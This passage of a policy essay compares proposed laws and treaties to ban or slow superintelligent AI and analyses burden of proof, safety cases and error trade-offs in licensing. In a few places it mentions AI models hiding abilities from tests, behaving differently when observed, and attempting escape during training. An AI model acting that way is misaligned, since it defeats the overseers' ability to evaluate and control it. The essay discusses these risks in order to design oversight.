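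The provision on self-modification has a similar difficulty. Many AI agents save notes for later use or rewrite their own instructions, which a strict regulator could call modifying their functions. Casar has also spoken of banning "AI building AI". Common Dreams describes this as models making more advanced versions of themselves without human input, which would not cover a laboratory where people still direct the work. The sponsors' press release, published in Orlando Advocate, refers to the "capacity" to develop new AI in place of humans, which a model might have even while people direct the work.

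### The British bill and ControlAI's draft for Congress

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* lists three aims for the bill: to prohibit superintelligence in the UK, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to start UK-led negotiations on an international agreement. The listed aims do not include a general pause or a new government department.

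The British draft would restrict precursors, such as chips and existing AI systems, at home first. This is hard to reconcile with Leahy and Alfour's argument for ControlAI that a country should restrict them only together with others. The drawback might be small if the restrictions covered only research close to superintelligence, but ControlAI's short description does not specify their extent.

ControlAI has shared a separate draft for the United States with congressional offices in both parties. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* explains that the draft would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. A developer could therefore continue a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, as long as the result would not be superintelligent. This makes the draft easier for Republicans to support than the Sanders–Casar bill. It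 also gives officials less time to notice a dangerous system, because developers would face no pause or charter requirement before training unless the draft provided for licences, as ControlAI's earlier briefs did.

### Laws that would slow development without a ban

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 includes an outline of possible legislation. Common Dreams (2026) lists its main elements:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
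- independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it develops its models further

Amodei's outline deals with internal use more directly than the Sanders–Casar bill, which requires final approval before public release. Under the bill, a company could keep a model unreleased for years and use it for research. The bill's ban on AI building AI would cover some of that use, but the outline would require an assessment before any internal use began.

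The waiting period limits how quickly generations of models can follow one another. If developers must wait d days after each model before starting work on its successor, at most about 365 ÷ d generations can appear in a year, however fast AI does the research. That is roughly four a year with a 90-day wait and six with a 60-day wait. If each generation doubled the length of task that a model can complete, that length could grow 16-fold a year with the 90-day wait and 64-fold with the 60-day wait. Doubling every four months, which is close to recent estimates, gives an eightfold increase a year.

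On these assumptions the wait would prevent a sudden runaway but would not slow the present pace. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit concerned with AI safety, similarly called the proposed periods "too fast". An older model could also keep working on the successor during the wait. If the rule covered only new models, a company might avoid the wait entirely by continuously improving one model.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Those powers are a kind of tripwire, but the bill includes no ban on superintelligence or general pause. A related bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. That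 ability would be useful under any of the other schemes, since an order to halt achieves little if the developer can't carry it out.

### What each side argues against the other

Slowing the path to superintelligence gives researchers more time to learn how to control it, so Miotti's claim that this "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" is too strong. But the extra time helps only if they succeed before superintelligence arrives, and a law that only sets a pace does not cover the case where they fail. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgement with the company.

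Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might do later, so companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The objection also applies to the last stage of the Sanders–Casar bill, where the department would approve large models individually. The bill would still ban superintelligence, but it has no compute cap to keep licensed models well below that level.

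Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He points out that the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October, would override some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. That record is a reason to distrust Anthropic as a sponsor, but it doesn't make the proposals worse.

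Sanders and Casar make a similar point about the whole industry. They note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and on 3 September they claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to keep this promise. That was an exaggeration, because OpenAI had paused some training in August. But OpenAI chose when to restart, so the sponsors' case for a binding rule still holds.

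Amodei opposes a ban or a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors of the American bill but preferred "a more measured approach". Blaze Media's opinion column *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but objects to the proposed regulator. It cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025, but concedes that this doesn't prove an AI department would fail.

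The column's other objection, that a cabinet department would be open to political pressure, is more serious. The president could fire the secretary at will, and the government had already restricted Anthropic's models in June during a quarrel with the company. Amodei's outline and the FRONTIER Act carry the same risk because they would also let the government stop a model, though a biased official would have to act against one model at a time. ControlAI's commission, with its staggered terms, would be more independent, but it would have more seats to fill, and vacancies could prolong a pause that depended on it.

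### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals has become law. The table shows their status at the end of November 2026, or as last reported before then.

| Proposal | Bans superintelligence | Rules for weaker systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes | Pause, then charters and approval before release | Senate bill S. 5493 and House bill H.R. 10538, both in committee |
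| Sobel bill | Yes | Monitoring and restriction of precursors | Introduced in September as a private member's bill |
| ControlAI's US draft | Yes | Other development continues | Shared with congressional offices by September |
| Amodei's outline | No | Assessments, outside tests, power to block, waiting period | Essay; no bill |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Audits and power to intervene | Bipartisan House proposal |

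Both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again. They wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won both chambers, which it did in November. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need four more senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the bill would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

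Trump is likely to veto it. He told the United Nations in September that the country that wins superintelligence "wins", and his Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before a model's release. Wiblin thinks a veto-proof majority would probably take another shock as great as the Hugging Face attack or the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who warned that AI could kill everyone. He expects "ban superintelligence" to be the slogan if one comes. Until then he recommends smaller steps, such as better protection for model weights, hearings under oath, and money for the government's AI standards centre in a spending bill that the president can't easily veto.

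The British bill's main obstacle is a lack of parliamentary time. The government controls most of the House of Commons timetable, and a normal session sets aside only 13 Fridays for bills from individual members. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. More than 70 parliamentarians from several parties have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill, which would remove that obstacle.

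### What one country can do before others join

An American ban would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which are most of the companies known to be close to the frontier. A British ban would cover Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. Either ban could fail if a company moved its researchers and training runs abroad, unless the ban also applied to the country's nationals there, as laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention do.

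The charter would give the United States some influence over foreign developers, since it would apply to companies that sell advanced AI as well as those that build it. A French or Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to give American inspectors access to its systems and staff. The rule would do little about published weights, which anyone can download, or about companies willing to sell only in other countries. The Sanders–Casar bill would also direct the government to use export controls and seek international agreements.

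The pause is the main drawback of the American bill, because it blocks systems that people could control and sell. If Chinese companies are nine months behind and keep up their pace, they would catch up during a nine-month American pause, although American developers could still use the models already on sale and run experiments below 10²⁵ operations. If the department took two years to staff, the Chinese companies could be well ahead by then. Casar has acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement, and answers that no other industry regulates itself by its own tolerance for risk.

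Sanders compares the treaty he wants to the arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty removed missiles on both sides under mutual inspection, so the comparison supports a joint pause better than one the United States begins alone. The United States could instead start with the charter and inspections, and halt training only when China accepted the same limit. It would then have working inspectors to offer in the negotiations, but large training runs would continue until then.

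Miotti would combine an American ban with bilateral agreements, backed by deterrence and by Western control of the chips needed for frontier training. He wants a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and prevent anyone else from building it, with no global regulator. This would be quicker to set up than the MIRI agreement's Coalition Technical Body, but China would have no inspectors in American data centres and so could not check that the United States was obeying its own ban.

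## Who must prove what at each level

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and therefore who loses if it is inconclusive. A criminal court acquits a defendant whose guilt is in doubt, while a drug regulator keeps a medicine off the market if its safety is in doubt. Evidence about advanced AI is often inconclusive, because tests miss abilities and nobody can reliably predict what a model will learn. How strict a hybrid regime is therefore depends on how it decides doubtful cases as well as on its numerical limits.

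### Four questions for each level

Any rule about proof has to settle who provides the evidence, how strong it must be (the standard of proof), who judges it, and what happens if it is inconclusive. The table gives the answers for each level of the MIRI agreement, for ControlAI's rule on safety cases, and for a regime with only tripwires.

| Rule | Who brings evidence | Standard | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive |
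|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: run below 10²² FLOP | Nobody | None | Nobody | The run goes ahead |
| MIRI: run in the licence band | The developer, who discloses code, data and size | Approved methods only; otherwise unstated | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | The run doesn't start |
| MIRI: tripwire in a licensed run | The CTB | "Worrisome" abilities or behaviour | The CTB | The run continues unless the CTB pauses it, and then waits until the CTB judges it safe |
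| MIRI: unauthorised run above the cap | Whoever discovers the run | Size and lack of permission are enough | The CTB and the Executive Council | Doubt about the developer's aim counts against the developer |
| ControlAI: safety case | The developer | A "robust" argument | The regulator | Nobody may build or use the system |
| Tripwires only | The regulator | A test result fixed in advance | The regulator | The run goes ahead |

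Developers don't have to show that small runs are safe because the drafters have, in effect, already made that case for all of them. Scher and colleagues observe that models trained with about 10²² FLOP "have so far appeared to be innocuous", and they want the CTB to keep checking whether that remains true.

At the licence level, the developer has to prove facts about the training run, such as which methods it uses, but does not have to prove that the model will be safe. Either inspector can refuse a licence without giving a reason, so a developer who proves every fact may still be refused.

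The burden of proof shifts to the developer when a licensed run crosses a tripwire. Suppose one test in twenty produces an odd result that could be an escape attempt or a software fault. Training continues until the CTB issues an order. After that, the run stays stopped while the result is ambiguous, and the developer needs more evidence to resume it.

The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let the government issue emergency orders, but a court would promptly review them, so officials would soon have to defend their reasons to a judge. The government would also accredit the outside organisations that check developers, and eventually assign one to each area of risk so that developers could no longer choose a lenient examiner.

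The MIRI agreement also puts the burden of proof on hardware owners. A factory that the CTB can't track must stop making AI chips until acceptable monitoring is in place. Broken chips count as working until the CTB certifies their destruction. The agreement is more lenient with states. To inspect a suspected secret site, the accuser needs "credible information" and the consent of both the United States and China, so the site goes uninspected if either country finds the evidence unconvincing.

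### The presumption about large runs

Under Article II, paragraph 2(a) of the MIRI agreement, AI development that breaks the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation from the CTB "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors therefore do not have to prove what the developer intended, which is difficult when the developer controls the documents.

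If a national weather service trains a forecasting model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without asking permission, the run counts under Article II as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if nobody there wants superintelligence and the model can't hold a conversation. The draft doesn't mention any way for the service to prove that the run wasn't such an attempt.

Other laws that infer intent from quantity usually let the accused rebut the inference. In Singapore, courts presume that a person caught with more than two grams of pure heroin meant to traffic it, unless that person proves otherwise. The MIRI draft could include a similar exception, but a secret laboratory would then claim that its training run was for weather forecasting, and inspectors would again have to argue about motives. It would be safer to let evidence of a harmless purpose reduce the penalty, but not to let the run continue.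 A real weather service would then lose its model but face a lighter penalty than a project seeking superintelligence.

Article XII permits cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes when there is "credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Because Article II treats a large unauthorised training run as having that aim, the attacking state needs credible evidence only of the run. Such evidence can be wrong, as in 2003, when the American and British governments justified the invasion of Iraq with intelligence about weapons stockpiles that did not exist.

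The draft contains some protection against such mistakes. A strike must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. But the attacker judges the evidence first, and the Executive Council reviews the strike only afterwards. The United States or China could also block a finding against itself.

The scope of the presumption is also unclear. Article IV contains the cap, the post-training limit and the lower threshold above which a run needs approval. If an unapproved run counts as breaking a "limit", a university that trained a model with 2 × 10²² FLOP and forgot to report it would be legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. That would be absurd, since inspectors might well have approved the run. The drafters could avoid this by naming only the cap and the post-training limit in the clause.

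### What it takes to prove safety

ControlAI's rule goes much further than the MIRI licence because the developer must argue that the system itself is safe. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer usually prepares the safety case, and does so before a major decision. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and set out a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

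For a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, the objective might be that it won't help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model doesn't know enough, and support this with tests by biologists. If the model does know enough, the developer would have to argue that filters block the dangerous answers, with evidence from people who tried to get round them. That argument would fail if the developer published the weights, because users could remove the filters, so the developer would need a new case.

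A safety case is easiest to make for a weak model, which has no dangerous abilities. As models improve, developers have to rely more on safeguards and on the models' own behaviour, whose reliability is harder to show.

ControlAI's requirement that the argument be "robust" is open to interpretation. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of harm, and that developers show they are below it. Its illustrative figures are 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control or a major biological attack, 1 in 10,000 for severe misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper doesn't specify whether the figures apply to each model, company or year. If they apply to each model, and 1,000 models each exactly meet the limit for loss of control, the chance of at least one widespread loss of control is about 1%. For economic shocks,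 the chance of at least one is 63%.

Nuclear developers must show that a reactor design would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A fleet of 400 reactors that only just met this standard would still have one such accident every 25 years on average.

Engineers can estimate how likely a reactor is to fail because they know roughly how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data for the parts of a neural network. Testing alone would require about 300,000 attempts without a failure to give 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in 100,000 attempts. Those attempts would also have to resemble real conditions, which is impossible for a test of whether a system would take over the world.

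*Affirmative safety* suggests evidence about how a model behaves, what happens inside it, and how its developer trained it. To test behaviour, a novice could train a model by giving it feedback, and an expert could then check whether the model had learned the task or only how to please the novice. To test methods for looking inside models, examiners could give a developer 100 models that behave identically and ask it to find the ones that have learned to misbehave when nobody is watching. The paper acknowledged in 2024 that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that would greatly strengthen a safety argument.

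The 2023 treaty draft by Miotti sets a standard that is easier to prove, since an auditor can check whether a developer follows the required safeguards. But a developer can follow every procedure and still produce a dangerous model.

The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for danger. Under a tripwire-only regime, a developer gains from weak tests, because a run continues if nobody finds anything. A safety-case rule gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, because it loses if the evidence is weak.

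A developer has a reason to present only the test results it likes. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that runs the test ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one pass. Regulators can prevent this by requiring developers to register their tests before running them and to report every result, as American law does for most drug trials.

### An example with 1,000 runs

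The choice between these rules depends partly on how many mistakes each would lead to. Suppose companies propose 1,000 training runs, 50 of which would cause serious harm if they went ahead. These figures are invented.

Under a tripwire-only regime, tests catch 80% of the dangerous runs and wrongly stop 10% of the safe ones. Under a rule that requires proof of safety, regulators stop 99% of the dangerous runs but also half of the safe ones, because many honest developers can't prove their runs are safe. The table adds two extremes for comparison.

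| Rule | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50 | 0 |
| Tripwires only | 10 | 95 |
| Proof of safety | 0.5 on average | 475 |
| Total ban | 0 | 950 |

The proof rule prevents 9.5 more dangerous runs than tripwires do, but it also blocks 380 more safe ones, or 40 for each extra dangerous run prevented. It is therefore better if one dangerous run harms society more than 40 times as much as blocking one safe run does.

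By the same calculation, tripwires are better than no rule if a dangerous run is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as blocking a safe one (95 ÷ 40). A total ban is better than the proof rule only if a dangerous run is more than 950 times as harmful (475 ÷ 0.5), because the ban blocks 475 more safe runs to prevent, on average, half a dangerous one.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

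The break-even figure between tripwires and the proof rule comes from a short formula:

break-even = (safe runs ÷ dangerous runs) × (extra share of safe runs stopped) ÷ (extra share of dangerous runs prevented)

In the example, this is (950 ÷ 50) × 0.4 ÷ 0.19 = 40. A lower figure favours the proof rule. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even |
|---|---|
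| None | 40 |
| Only 5 of the 1,000 runs are dangerous | 419 |
| 200 of the runs are dangerous | 8.4 |
| Tests catch 95% of dangerous runs | 190 |
| Tests catch 40%, because models hide abilities | 13 |
| The proof rule lets through 10% of dangerous runs | 76 |
| The proof rule stops 90% of safe runs | 80 |

Tripwires become more attractive as tests improve, and even more so as danger becomes rarer. The row in which models hide their abilities makes the proof rule look better than it should, though, because safety cases rely on many of the same tests. If regulators responded to unreliable tests by rejecting 90% of safe runs, the figure in that row would be about 26 instead of 13.

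The formula also supports using different rules for runs of different sizes. Suppose a dangerous run is as bad as blocking 500 safe ones, and the error rates are the same at every level.

| Size of run | Assumed share that is dangerous | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 100,000 | No rule |
| Licence band | 1 in 20 | Proof of safety |
| Above the cap | 1 in 2 | Total ban |

A single judgement about cost therefore leads to something like a hybrid regime. The middle column is the weak point, because nobody has measured these shares and the error rates would probably get worse as models became more capable.

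The rules can also be combined. If inspectors tested the runs that had already passed the proof rule, and caught 80% of the remaining dangerous ones, only 0.1 dangerous runs would get through on average. The tests would block another 47 or 48 safe runs. That is worthwhile if a dangerous run does more than about 119 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, but only if the tests check for things the safety case did not cover.

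If a single dangerous run could kill everyone, the chance that at least one gets through matters more than the average number that do. The proof rule lets through half a dangerous run on average, but the chance of at least one is about 40%. Under tripwires alone, at least one is almost certain to get through. Both estimates assume that mistakes are independent. If the tests share a blind spot, the misses will cluster. Anyone who expected the first dangerous run to kill everyone would reject both rules, and this is the drafters' main argument for a cap on size that doesn't depend on judging each model.

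The same reasoning could justify checking too many runs. Suppose blocking a safe run costs $100 million, and extinction costs $1 million for each of eight billion people. One fatal run then costs as much as blocking 80 million safe ones. At the example's error rates, leaving small runs unchecked would make sense only if fewer than about one in 640 million were fatal, and nobody could show that. Scher and colleagues leave small runs alone partly because small clusters are hard to find.

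### Whether a duty to prove safety is a permanent ban

If a regulator demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt that a model is safe, no general-purpose model would pass, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like for a neural network. A rule that appears to allow safe general-purpose models would then ban them all. To avoid this, the regulator might accept a weak substitute, such as thousands of pages of documents that only large firms can afford to produce, or proof of something narrow, like a model never using a particular insult. Neither would do much to prevent a catastrophe.

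The objection to ControlAI's wording is strong if "robust" means certain. But a regulator can accept less than certainty, and the developer of a narrow model, such as one that marks tumours on scans, can show from the model's design that it can't write malware.

Defenders of the rule can also point out that developers know more about their models than anyone else. If the public had to prove danger, officials would depend on information held by companies that profit from keeping it to themselves. Makers of bridges, toys and electrical goods already must show that their products are safe, but they have accepted methods for doing so. A bridge engineer can calculate the load a beam will bear, while AI developers have no comparable calculation.

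Supporters of a ban on superintelligence accept that nobody can meet the burden of proof now, and this is their reason for the ban. *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that an uncontrolled superintelligence is vastly easier to build than a controlled one and that both lie on the same technical path, so without a ban somebody would build the uncontrolled kind first. On this view, a ban would give people time to finish the safety research, and whether the ban became permanent would depend on whether they finished.

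If a ban can be lifted on proof of safety, somebody must eventually be able to meet the standard of proof. Under the treaty Miotti proposed in 2023, an international agency could lift the compute cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would do the research, produce the evidence and judge it. It might be too cautious ever to lift the cap, or so ambitious that it lifts it too soon, and the treaty provides no outside judge. A separate panel with access to the agency's work but no part in it would be a better judge.

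Aguirre would also make developers of systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Safer designs would qualify for protection from this liability. That would give developers a reason to build a more limited system even if no regulator could prove the alternative dangerous. But a company can't pay for more damage than its assets and insurance cover.

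### Precaution and its critics

The idea that doubt should count against a dangerous activity is often called the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to the threat of extinction from AI and notes that its use has spread from environmental protection to public health and potentially dangerous technologies.

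In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side of a decision. Banning a new medicine avoids its side effects but leaves patients with the disease, so the principle, taken literally, forbids both the medicine and the ban. He argued that people think it tells them what to do because they notice some risks and ignore others.

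The halt in the MIRI agreement has dangers of its own, from delayed cures to abuse of surveillance powers. Nobody can prove that these harms won't happen, so a strict rule requiring proof of safety would forbid the halt as well as the AI. Scher and colleagues answer this objection by comparing the dangers. They argue, for example, that present trends carry a far greater risk of authoritarian rule than a halt would, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence.

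Sunstein supported a narrower precautionary principle, under which governments take special care against the worst outcomes when they can't assign probabilities to them, while still considering cost. Supporters of a ban can add that governments can end a halt that proves unnecessary, but nobody can reverse extinction. This difference is important, but a halt can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient waiting for a cure it delayed.

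A precautionary rule must also specify how likely a danger has to be before the rule applies. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines this problem for a different question, whether AI systems can suffer. It argues that if people can't tell whether the probability is above or below the threshold, they can't be confident that they are applying the rule correctly.

Disagreement about the risk of an AI disaster matters only if the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% could still agree on a ban, because both estimates are far above the 1 in 100,000 that *Affirmative safety* uses for loss of control. For a training run of 10²³ FLOP, reasonable estimates might range from almost zero to well above that limit, so the disagreement could matter.

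According to the same paper on consciousness, the principle justifies only measures with relatively small downsides. A decades-long halt to general-purpose AI would have more serious downsides, so its supporters can't rely on precaution alone and need to argue that the danger outweighs them.

### Drug approval as a comparison

American drug law shows how much depends on what happens when a regulator has doubts. From 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the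 United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug, and to show that the drug worked.

No AI proposal sets a standard of proof as specific as the FDA's for drugs. The FDA has usually wanted two good trials, each with no more than a 2.5% chance that a useless drug would appear to work. The chance that a useless drug would pass both by luck is at most 1 in 1,600.

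Strict standards of proof can delay or block good products. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 rules had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market, although others blamed a shortage of scientific opportunities. During the AIDS epidemic, patients protested that they were dying while the FDA waited for certainty, and in 1992 the agency began to approve some drugs for serious illnesses on earlier evidence. As in the worked example, the right standard fell as the harm from blocking a good product rose.

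The comparison with drugs is weaker in two respects. Unlike a drug, a model may behave better when it detects a test, and its weights can't be recalled once they are published.

An inspector under the MIRI agreement also has to approve a model before it is trained, whereas the FDA judges a drug that already exists, after trials that begin with a few volunteers and small doses. Licences could copy these trials by allowing growth in steps. A developer would train with 10²² FLOP, submit the model for tests, and then get permission to double the computation. Seven doublings would reach the cap. Regulators would have evidence about a smaller version of the same model before each decision, though an ability might still appear suddenly between two steps.

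Such steps would not make it safe to continue up to superintelligence, because the first test of a superintelligence could put everyone at risk, whereas the first volunteers in a drug trial accept a risk to themselves.
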